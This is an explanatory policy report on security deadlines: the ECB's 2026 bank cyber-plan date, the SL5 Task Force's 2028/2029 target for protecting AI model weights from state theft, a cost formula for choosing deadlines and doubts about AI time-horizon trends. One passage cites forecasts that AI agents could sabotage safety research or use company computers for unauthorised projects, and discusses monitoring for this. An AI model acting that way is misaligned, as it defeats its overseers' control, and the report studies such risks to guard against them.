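The ECB set its date in anticipation of harm, not in response to damage at banks. In June, the European supervisory authorities had reported that banks and other financial firms were having relatively few major cybersecurity incidents, according to Mondaq. The ECB's later figures are similar. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that malicious actions accounted for a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of these had little impact. About a fifth of cyber incidents originated with outside suppliers.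 Someone who doubts the threat can cite these figures, though they come from a period when few attackers can have had the strongest models.

#### What followed 31 October

According to InfoCom, the ECB has planned no penalties for banks that miss the date, but it can use the plans to compare banks and step in where it finds gaps. Buch also announced an analysis across all the plans and promised to share its conclusions with the banks, but she did not commit to publishing them.

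Less than three weeks after the deadline, the ECB published the results of its annual review of the banks. Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026) reports that 92% of the supervised banks had deficiencies in cybersecurity, managing supplier risk, or the controls on their computer systems. This suggests that nearly every bank had weaknesses to address in its action plan, but the figure covers both minor and serious weaknesses and does not measure the quality of the plans.

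The ECB imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks in 2026, and their number fell by about half from the previous year. Only 12% of the new measures concerned operational risk, the category that includes failures of computer systems. That low share is not necessarily a sign of leniency, even beside the 92%, because the ECB had streamlined its review to concentrate on the most severe risks. Buch's letter had also already told the banks to fix the weaknesses that earlier inspections had found, so those weaknesses did not need new measures.

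Buch said that the more serious a bank's deficiencies are, the more intensive the follow-up will be, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). For 2027 to 2029, the ECB plans on-site inspections of cybersecurity and suppliers, simulated attacks on banks' systems, and analysis of AI-driven threats. A bank that submitted a weak plan on time may therefore face more intensive follow-up than one that submitted a good plan a week late.

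### Why London and Washington set no date

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning "sensible" on the day it appeared but objected to its method. "It's not about issuing edicts," he told reporters, according to CNA. He wanted supervisors and banks to meet and share what they know about the system's weaknesses. The Bank of England had long given British banks firm advice on cyber defence but had not set public deadlines.

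Bailey's approach has an advantage when the threat is changing quickly. Supervisors and banks can discuss a newly discovered weakness the same week, whereas a plan due in four months can encourage a bank to spend those months writing the plan. But under his approach, a bank with more pressing business can keep postponing the work, and nobody outside those discussions can tell. Buch's date at least forces every board to allocate money and name someone responsible.

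Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke on the same day and favoured proportionate rules and "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI. Like Buch, she emphasised governance and controls, but she wanted to let banks innovate. Her speech explains the Fed's general attitude to AI in banking better than it explains the absence of a cyber deadline, because a bank could be free to adopt AI and still have to patch its servers by a set date.

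The heads of the British and American cyber agencies were also concerned about the threat, and had signed the "months" statement two weeks earlier. Although only one side set a date, the difference in practice is smaller than that suggests. Buch's reading list for the banks includes a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury issued in May. American banks with large euro-area units had to write plans for the ECB whatever the Fed preferred, and they may find it simpler to improve shared systems once for every country.

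### Where the dates came from

The dates in the executive order and CISA's directive, like FedRAMP's, are counted from the day of issue. No authority calculated its date from a trend in AI capabilities. The last column of the table shows what part AI played in each.

| Measure (2026) | Who has to act | What is due, and when | If they are late | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | US federal departments | Organising tasks by 2 July or 1 August | No penalty in the order | Justified; no model or measurement cited |
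| CISA's Directive 26-04, 10 June | US civilian agencies | Fixes within 3, 14 or 60 days or at the next upgrade, starting by 7 December | CISA reports on progress every year | Justified; CISA chose three days as fast but feasible |
| FedRAMP notice, 16 June | Certified cloud providers | New vulnerability rules by 7 December | Corrective plan until 7 March 2027, then loss of certification | Indirect, through CISA's directive |
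| Five Eyes statement, 22 June | Nobody; an appeal to leaders | Five actions, with no date | No consequence | A forecast of "months", with no figures |
| ECB letter, 7 July | About 110 large euro-area banks | Action plan by 31 October | No planned penalty; supervisors follow up with each bank | Justified by a long-term shift; new models probably prompted the timing |
| Bank of England and Federal Reserve remarks, 7 July | Nobody | No comparable date | No consequence | Bailey prefers shared knowledge; Bowman prefers a lighter touch |

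## Why do plans to protect AI models from theft aim at 2028 or 2029?

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from the leading AI companies, wants those companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029 of protecting their models against the most capable states. This timeline is longer than the deadlines that authorities set in summer 2026, which ran for days or months. The task force says work should start now because AI may soon automate much of AI research, and because secure buildings, chips and staff take years to prepare.

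### Why a state would steal a model

Training a model costs far more than running it. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a large model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the Task Force, added in her talk *Security* that a thief can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

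The motive to steal a model grows if the model can do AI research. The Task Force's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), names a company close to fully automating its research as a primary case for SL5. A state that stole such a company's model could use it to build better ones.

Thiergart argued that a state with good models of its own would still have a reason to sabotage a rival, even if it had little reason to steal. If two countries were level when AI research began to speed itself up, she said, an attack that delayed one of them by weeks or months might put it behind for good. Her argument depends on progress compounding very fast, which nobody has yet observed.

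Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they fill terabytes, which is too much for anyone to memorise or dictate. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can give away a valuable research method. A company could therefore keep its weights safe and still leak the knowledge of how to train them.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to access a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined each security level by the strongest attacker it should withstand. The figures below come from Dean's (2025) summary in *Security Forecast*.

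| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Length and size of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months; about 10 people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | A year; about 100 people |
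| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years; about 1,000 people |

States carry out more than a hundred operations a year worldwide of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they rarely carry out the kind that requires SL5. A company needs SL5 only if it is one of a state's top targets, and the Task Force expects automated AI research to make it one.

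RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what criminals can do but much less about what states can do. RAND also warned that it might be underestimating state capabilities, because most state operations never become public. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

In the Task Force's design for SL5, the company's most sensitive network has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay on that network in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, which run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose the weights take up eight terabytes, as Dean projects for December 2026, and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second (an invented figure, since the draft leaves the limit open). Copying the weights out at that rate would take about two and a half years, even if nobody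 noticed the intruder. The limit works only while the weights are much bigger than the results that staff need to take out.

The rooms have no windows, except where safety codes require them, and no wireless devices or video calls. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

### What a company cannot add late

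The March 2026 standard contains 43 controls, or individual security requirements, in ten families, adapted from SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SL5 needs many more controls, and Thiergart and colleagues began with the ones that take longest to put in place. They label the draft version 0.1 and expect to refine it significantly.

Under one control, SA-4, companies write security features into their contracts for AI chips. The chip has to deny the host computer access to its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and refuse unsigned code. Engineers must design these features in before "tapeout", when they send the finished design to the factory. A company that asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor to isolate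 memory, and that vendors do not claim their commercial designs resist physical attack. They list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

Another control, PE-19(1), is meant to stop a nearby spy from working out what computers are processing from the electromagnetic signals they give off. It requires shielding against radio signals and equipment that prevents leaks through the power lines. The shielding must be continuous across walls, floor and ceiling, even where pipes and cables pass through. A builder can plan for that, but adding it to a working data centre would mean rebuilding around machines that the company wants to keep running. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues more generally that including security features from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only way. A data centre that a company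 orders today without shielding may hold that company's best model in 2028.

The case for an early start is less clear for PS-3, the control on vetting staff. PS-3 calls for a long questionnaire modelled on the US government's clearance form and, for the most sensitive jobs, interviews with the employee and references. Checking one person this way need not take years, but building up enough cleared staff to run a whole site takes longer. The company may also need classified contracts or a change in the law, because private investigators cannot get all the information a government can. A government willing to help could shorten this lead time a good deal, but without that help, starting early may not be enough.

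Thiergart and colleagues do not give a number of months for any of these controls. Estimates for SL5 as a whole vary widely. Dean allows about 12 months to go from SL3 to SL5, with the government treating the work as a top priority. A forum summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says SL5 could take five years of research and development. A five-year effort that began when the Task Force was founded in March 2025 would end in March 2030, after the Task Force's target.

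### From the forecast to 2028 or 2029

The plans start from forecasts of much more capable AI. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that houses the taskforce, refers to predictions of artificial general intelligence within one to three years. It warns that, on the present course, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does. The 2026 standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor.

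These forecasts point to 2027 or 2028. Subtracting a lead time of several years gives a start date that has already passed, and Thiergart acknowledged in 2025, "I think we're probably about three years late". The target therefore looks more like the earliest date the group considers achievable than the date by which the forecasts imply SL5 must exist. If researchers came to expect automated AI research in 2035, the group could reasonably choose a later date, but if they came to expect it next spring, the group couldn't choose an earlier one, because nobody could finish the buildings any sooner.

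The target also allows more time than it once did. In May 2025 Thiergart said that the group wanted the option of SL5 to exist within three years, "ideally shorter", which meant May 2028 at the latest. The March 2026 standard gives the target as "2028/2029", which is up to 19 months later, and doesn't explain the change. The group may have learned more about the work, since it had spent much of the time in between running workshops with the people who would have to do it.

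The Task Force aims to have SL5 running within six months of a company's decision to take up the option. A company that decided at the end of 2029 might therefore not be protected until mid-2030. To have SL5 in place when a dangerous model is ready, it would have to decide six months earlier, which would again mean relying on a forecast.

### Two other timetables

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It compares the security of a fictional leading US company with the abilities of that company's best model. The "hacking horizon" is the length of task that the AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a top team of five would need. This scale differs from METR's, which is based on how long individuals take.

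| Date | Security of the weights | Hacking horizon | AI research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SL2 | 50 minutes | 1.3 times normal |
| December 2026 | SL3 | 5 hours | 2 times |
| April 2027 | SL3 | 24 hours | 5 times |
| August 2027 | SL4 | 400 hours | 25 times |
| December 2027 | SL5 | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times |

SL5 arrives earlier in the scenario than in the Task Force's plan, but still too late to stop China from stealing the company's best model in early 2027, when security is at SL3. The theft is part of why the US government steps in to help.

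The December 2027 date depends on the pace of events in the *AI 2027* scenario. Ten people whom Dean polled gave an average 41.5% chance that one of the largest planned data centres would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because AI and the government both move fast in the scenario. Someone who rejects *AI 2027*'s capability forecasts therefore also has a reason to expect SL5 later.

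In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, starts from what a government could organise. Nevo says the United States would be "years away" from protecting its AI systems against hostile states if it needed to do so tomorrow. Nevo proposes a national programme of two to three years, led from the White House, that would work on software, hardware, staff and buildings together.

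To build secure data centres, the government would first study what is feasible and which existing sites it could convert. It would then set up small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and finally build full-size data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. This order lets engineers find their mistakes on a small site, but it also makes it hard to believe that the full-size data centres would be ready within the two to three years. Nevo gives no separate date for them.

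Nevo doubts that companies would pay for all this themselves. A company bears only part of the damage when a state steals or tampers with its model, and it falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Dean reports that 17 of 27 people polled at a security workshop in November 2024 also thought no company would achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. People who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most people do, so the poll is weak evidence of what companies will do.

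### Where official standards stand

A company that wanted to build for SL5 today would get little help from official standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the common standards with what a data centre for training frontier models needs. Most rely on defenders being able to inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, in volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle. The standards also include too little guidance on checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a company saves in case a training run fails, even though a stolen checkpoint is a working model.

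NIST has since published a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The draft covers the computing environment, including access, storage and protections built into hardware. It leaves buildings, power and cooling equipment, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative.

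Much of the work NIST left for later is work the Task Force put first because it takes longest. NIST's draft is also voluntary for private companies, although the lawyers note that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts. For now, neither document requires companies to meet the 2028 or 2029 dates.

### If the AI arrives first

A company that automated its AI research in mid-2027 would have no SL5 site for its model, but it could take quicker measures. It could give fewer employees access to the weights, require two people to approve every sensitive operation and limit how much data leaves its buildings. Nevo's pilot sites, if built by then, could provide emergency protection for a model whose importance became clear only after training. Measures like these would stop fewer attackers than SL5, but Thiergart argues that they are still worthwhile because they make an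 attack much more expensive.

Finishing SL5 late would still have some value, because a thief who copies a model in 2027 would not have later models, which are worth protecting if they are far better. But if the stolen model can itself do AI research, the thief may be able to use it to build its successors without stealing them. The faster someone expects automated research to compound, the less they can expect SL5 to help if it is finished a year after the theft.

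### Whether SL5 would keep out a top state

The Task Force claims only that SL5 "could plausibly" defeat a state's top-priority operation. RAND's examples give some reason for doubt, because US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft all suffered severe breaches despite having invested heavily in security.

Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. They do not know whether private vetting can be good enough, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has doctored to corrupt a model. They also question how much assurance it provides to let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, as the draft does.

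Spies are a particular worry. The ten people in Dean's second poll gave, on average, a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project tried to screen them out. The weights might still be safe, since nobody can enter an enclave alone and the cap on outgoing data applies to everyone. But a spy might steal research methods by memorizing them. RAND still calls protecting such methods "not intractable" and thinks companies can substantially reduce the risk.

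It would be hard to know whether any site had reached SL5. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. A site that failed would clearly fall short of SL5, but passing would not prove that a site had reached it, because SL5 requires withstanding years of effort by a rival and the test would involve only a few months of American effort.

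### What it would cost in research speed

Under SL5, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because the company would have to test and sign all code first. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since large data transfers between enclaves would require encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could still serve a model to customers under SL5.

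She also said that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. To limit the lost productivity, the standard lets AI-written experiments run outside the enclaves, on isolated computers with few privileges. Nobody has quantified the slowdown that would remain. A company deciding whether to adopt SL5 would want that figure most, because competitors without SL5 would not be slowed down.

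The Task Force replies that it wants an option rather than a mandate. Companies would prepare the buildings, chips and staff now, carry on working as they do today, and accept the restrictions only if a model became important enough. Nevo makes the same argument and adds that having the tools ready does not in itself slow AI down. This answers much of the objection about speed but less of the one about cost, since someone has to pay for a shielded building even if no one turns on the full protection.

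It also leaves the decision to companies that have a commercial reason to delay, and a theft might not prompt them to act. Respondents to Dean's second poll thought that if a state stole a frontier model in 2027, the US government would be slightly more likely than not to take more than a month to find out or to never find out.

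## Why set a date before the danger has been demonstrated?

The SL5 Task Force asks companies to prepare shielded buildings and special chips before anyone has demonstrated that a model can run AI research on its own. A company could spend the money and find that the danger comes much later than expected, or never. Several arguments support setting a date anyway, though some apply only to slow or expensive measures.

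### When the work takes longer than the warning

Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of a danger and the danger itself. If a protection takes longer than that to put in place, anyone who waits for the sign will finish too late. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, apply this reasoning to extremely advanced AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that new laws, institutions and physical defences may need years of work, so a government that starts on them once the capabilities exist will not have them in time.

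The warning time could also shrink. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress might become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI fully automating AI research. If an alarming test result then appeared when models were a year away from a dangerous level at today's pace, defenders would have about five weeks to respond. The calculation assumes that nothing else slows the research down. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on one possible obstacle, a shortage of computing power. Training time could be another, since training runs can take three months or more.

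A sceptic can reply that AI is taking over AI research gradually, so developers will see the danger coming. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, think the change is unlikely to catch developers off guard. They suggest tracking indicators such as how much code AI writes, and strengthening controls as automation increases. A company could then start work when the indicators begin to rise, without setting a date.

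Waiting until the danger has been demonstrated might leave little time to prepare. In the 16 months from January 2025 to May 2026, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80%, according to company figures reported by Chan and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices require more than two years of preparation. A company that began preparing one of these in January 2025 would still have been working on it in January 2027, eight months after AI's share had passed 80%. Writing code is only part of research, though, and AI's progress on the other parts may leave more time.

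This argument supports an early date for preparing a measure, but not necessarily for activating it. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare plans in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Most of the work of reaching SL5 is preparation, so a company has to commit to most of the cost before the evidence arrives. Limiting how many employees can access a model's weights takes much less preparation, so a company can more safely wait before doing it.

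Without a date, the preparation may not start. METR wrote in its 2025 letter to the US government that research on how to show an AI system is safe would take time and might attract little investment before an incident.

### AI research as a natural deadline

A long lead time is a reason to start early, but it does not determine when to finish. Clymer and colleagues propose that AI developers prepare measures against extreme risks by the time AI agents become strong researchers and engineers, which they call a "natural deadline." Their proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government.

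They expect several dangers to become severe soon after that point. AI agents could sabotage safety research or use a company's computers for unauthorised projects. A stolen model could keep improving in the thief's hands, and governments might not recognise new threats in time to respond.

Clymer and colleagues describe two thresholds and what developers should have in place by each. A laboratory reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested, even where AI does the work, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. Threshold Two is reached when agents could gain catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and limited computing power. By then, developers should be reporting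 catastrophic risks rapidly to their governments, and their security should withstand very well-resourced attackers.

Both thresholds are events, so dating them requires a forecast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies expect to hand over all of their AI research, including the decisions, to AI agents between 2027 and 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Two years of preparation starting in December 2026 would end in December 2028, after Lifland and colleagues' date and at the very end of the companies' range.

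Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that Threshold Two may never arrive, because fast and cheap improvement through software alone may be impossible. This is a problem for their proposal, which ties the strongest security to that threshold. A company could spend years building that security and never face the situation that justified it.

The security would still have some value. METR pointed out in its letter that a developer whose model is safe from theft can choose to release it, share it with trusted partners or keep it private. A theft takes that choice away, even if the stolen model never learns to improve itself. It is much less clear whether this benefit alone is worth the cost of SL5.

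The natural deadline also applies mainly to AI developers. A bank may be in danger earlier, because a model does not need to be good at AI research to find flaws and write exploits.

### Being late can cost more than being early

Sarma and colleagues discuss the costs of bad timing in chapter 6 of their RAND report on forecasting human-level AI. They disclose that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised the text. The chapter relies more on reasoning than on new data, so readers can check most of it.

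Supporters of early action argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may deploy systems with dangerous abilities and no safeguards. If it does not arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and for ways to test and monitor AI, but it can still use them.

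Sarma and colleagues conclude that security and safety policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. But they weigh the harm of being unprepared only against the cost of building "evaluation infrastructure" too soon, and a testing team costs far less than a shielded data centre. They also say that demonstrated capabilities should inform security policy, and they warn against triggers that automatically set off a response. Their argument is therefore a strong case for testing early but a weaker one for building SL5 sites early.

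#### A formula for the date

Three quantities make the trade-off between finishing a protection too early and too late exact. Let *E* be the cost of each month that the protection is finished too early, such as the running costs of a secure building that nobody needs yet. Let *L* be the harm from each month that the dangerous capability exists without the protection. Let *p* be the probability that the capability has arrived by the deadline.

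Now consider moving the deadline back by one month. If the capability has already arrived, the delay costs an extra *L*. If it has not, the delay saves *E*. On average, waiting pays as long as (1 − *p*) × *E* is greater than *p* × *L*. The two are equal when

*p = E / (E + L)*

so the best deadline is the date by which the capability has arrived with that probability. If lateness is nine times as costly as earliness, *p* is 1/10, and the planner should be ready by the date with a 10% chance of arrival. Someone who plans for the median date is treating the two mistakes as equally costly.

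Economists use the same formula for the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing demand. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) gives the best order as a percentile of demand that depends only on the costs of running out and of having stock left over. Electricity grid operators face a similar choice when deciding how much reserve power to hold, according to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015).

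Suppose a planner thinks the capability is equally likely to arrive in any month from January 2027 to December 2036. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Cost of a late month compared with an early month | Chance of arrival by the best deadline | Best deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | End of 2031 |
| 4 times | 20% | End of 2028 |
| 9 times | 10% | End of 2027 |
| 99 times | 1% | Early February 2027 |

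The formula gives a finishing date, so the planner still has to subtract the lead time to find the starting date. At a ratio of nine to one, a project that takes 24 months should have started at the end of 2025.

It also suggests why an authority might set the date instead of leaving it to companies, which bear only part of the damage from a theft. If a company bears all the losses from being early but only a ninth of the losses from being late, the two mistakes are equally bad for it, and its own best deadline is the end of 2031. The best deadline for society as a whole is four years earlier.

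#### What the formula leaves open

The planner needs a probability for every possible arrival date, and nobody can check whether those probabilities are right. The problem is worst for the small probabilities that a cautious deadline depends on. In August 2026, even the most aggressive model used by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, they concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI probably was speeding up progress by that much. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates as a weak signal, partly because such predictions have no track record.

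The formula also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of months early or late. If the planner in the example keeps the nine-to-one weighting but squares the number of months, the best deadline moves from the end of 2027 to the end of June 2029. Squaring gives long gaps much more weight, and the longest gaps in the example come from finishing years too early. Losses from theft may follow a different pattern, because a thief who copies a model in the first unprotected month has already done most of the damage, and further delay adds little.

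The most serious difficulty is the value of *L*. A planner who treats lateness as harmful enough gets an almost immediate deadline, whatever the forecast (see the last row of the table). A planner who counts a small chance of human extinction can make *L* as large as they like. Sarma and colleagues concede that, taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending". They add that the downsides of excessive precaution are easy to underestimate because they are diffuse and delayed. For example, rules meant to restrict dangerous AI could also cripple the AI tools that defenders use now.

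Supporters of early dates can still use the formula to find out whether their disagreement with people who want a different deadline is about the forecast, the harm of being late or the price of being early. The price is often the easiest to settle, because builders and suppliers can give quotes.

### Measures that are worth taking on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues try to avoid the spending problem by sorting policies by how much they depend on the forecast. Some are worth adopting whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends and forums for international coordination. Other policies, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, make sense only if very capable AI is close. Waiting also depends on the forecast, because a wait-and-see approach to helping displaced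 workers makes sense only if such AI is far away.

The same distinction holds between CISA's patching rules and SL5. Faster patching would help on any timeline, because attackers already use the flaws in CISA's catalogue. An authority can therefore set a deadline based on what agencies can manage, as CISA did. The case for SL5 by 2028 depends much more on the forecast, because a company that expects automated AI research in 2045 has little reason to pay for SL5 now.

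When a measure depends on the forecast, Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state that assumption openly and reconsider it as evidence comes in. The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that planners should be prepared for superintelligence in 2027, but that a plan is also bad if it fails when superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of that year. A laboratory that froze all other security work to finish one emergency project in 2027 would have such a plan.

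Many measures have some use on any timeline but are harder to justify if the danger is distant. A shielded data centre, for example, would also protect a company from ordinary spies, but few companies would build one for that reason alone. Knowing that a measure is useful on any timeline also doesn't settle how much to spend on it, and a government that wants good AI testing could still spend too much.

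Splitting a project into stages solves part of the problem. Designing a secure site and finding land for it cost far less than building it, and doing both early shortens the lead time if the company later decides to go ahead. The company can set a date for the design now and decide later whether to build. This works less well when construction alone takes longer than the warning the company expects to have.

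### A date that suppliers and competitors can share

An AI laboratory that wants more secure chips needs a manufacturer to design them, and the manufacturer needs to know that enough customers will buy them. If several laboratories announce that they will require the same features in 2029, the manufacturer can plan a product for that year. The laboratories can also budget for the chips without worrying that a competitor will save money by not buying them. According to an AI developer's policy quoted in METR's letter, the developer's safeguards reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

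The computer chip industry offers a precedent. Gordon Moore observed that chips were improving at a regular pace, and the industry's trade association later used that pace as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues say this helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment. Moore himself called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to keep up or fall behind.

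Chip makers had a commercial reason to keep to schedule, because they could sell the better chips they made. Security deadlines lack that incentive, since a company that finishes its defences on time may only have higher costs than its rivals. The precedent is therefore better evidence that a shared forecast can help people coordinate than that companies will meet a security deadline voluntarily. A legal requirement or a large customer could supply the missing incentive. FedRAMP's deadline does so because providers that miss it will lose their certification.

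If companies all plan around the same date, they also share any error in it. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI laboratories move in the same social circles and have similar incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If every company plans for 2029 and the danger arrives in 2027, none will happen to have finished early. Publishing the reasoning behind the date would at least let outsiders challenge it before companies sign their contracts.

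### What outsiders can check

A date gives outsiders a simple question to ask on a known day. With a capability threshold, they first have to find out whether a model has crossed it, and the company usually holds the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies' disclosures about how much of their research is automated are voluntary and sporadic, and that companies use their own measures. Anthropic reports that AI "leads" 26% of its research and development work, while OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures which company is closer to Clymer and colleagues' Threshold One. Even the companies would struggle to tell, because the threshold is defined by what would happen if they gave up their AI agents or laid off half their staff.

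The advantage disappears if nobody can tell whether the company has finished the work. The public knows when 31 October has passed but cannot see whether a bank's action plan is any good. A company facing a public date may also do the least that counts as completion, such as writing a policy that its staff do not follow. The problem is worse for security work, because a laboratory has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences.

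Independent inspection can deal with much of this without making the details public. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standardised reports to officials and outside auditors, and perhaps placing auditors inside some AI companies. Their aim is to track the automation of AI research, but the same auditors could check whether a security measure is in place by its due date. The auditors would also give outsiders better evidence about capability thresholds, which would reduce the advantage of dates over thresholds.

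## How reliable are the trends and forecasts behind the dates?

Published estimates of how long AI time horizons take to double range from 89 days to almost ten months. Horizons grow eightfold in about nine months at the fastest rate, and in nearly two and a half years at the slowest. Some of this gap reflects real differences between periods and kinds of work, but much of it comes from researchers' choices about which models to include, which tasks to set, how much computing power to allow and what to count as success. The same choices affect estimates of what a model can do today, which a planner also needs to calculate a date.

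### Three rates from one set of measurements

In January 2026 METR reported that horizons on its software tasks had doubled about every 200 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply horizons by about 3.5, 7 and 17, respectively.

The later starting points may give shorter doubling times because progress has sped up. If so, the 89-day figure is the best guide to the near future. But it relies on the fewest models, so a few unusually strong releases could change it a lot. Averaging the three figures would not solve this problem, because all three include the newest models.

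In March METR corrected its analysis, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% lower starting level delays the forecast arrival date by about a third of a doubling time, which is one month at the fastest of the three rates and two months at the slowest. For any target several doublings away, the choice of rate affects the date much more than this correction does.

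Nguyen and Fithian (2026) raised a more basic doubt about the scale itself in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, they found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while METR's assumption held fairly well outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

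Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted each system's overall ability without converting it into minutes, the points almost matched METR's chart. But some of their estimates for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes fell outside METR's margins of error. So the upward trend in ability looks more reliable than its conversion into human working time. Planners need that conversion to calculate a date, because the target is a number of hours.

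The translation can be much weaker outside software. In *Import AI 452*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises an MIT study of about 3,000 office and other job tasks, which collected 17,000 evaluations from workers who do such tasks. He reports that between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that the best models completed half the time rose from three or four hours to a week. For a 70% success rate, it rose from one minute to one hour. These changes imply a doubling about every four months at the 50% success rate and every two and a half months at 70%.

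The MIT researchers also found that success declined only slowly as tasks got longer. With such a slow decline, a small improvement in success greatly lengthens the horizon, and the result depends on which success rate the researcher picks. The MIT horizons also differ from METR's. GPT-5, released in the third quarter of 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's software tasks, compared with a week in the MIT study.

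### Why the longest tasks give the least certain results

Researchers can estimate a model's horizon well when it passes some tasks of about that length and fails others. The best models now pass most of the tasks in the older tests, so their estimated horizons depend on a few long ones. If one of those tasks suits AI or has flawed automatic scoring, the estimate can move by many hours.

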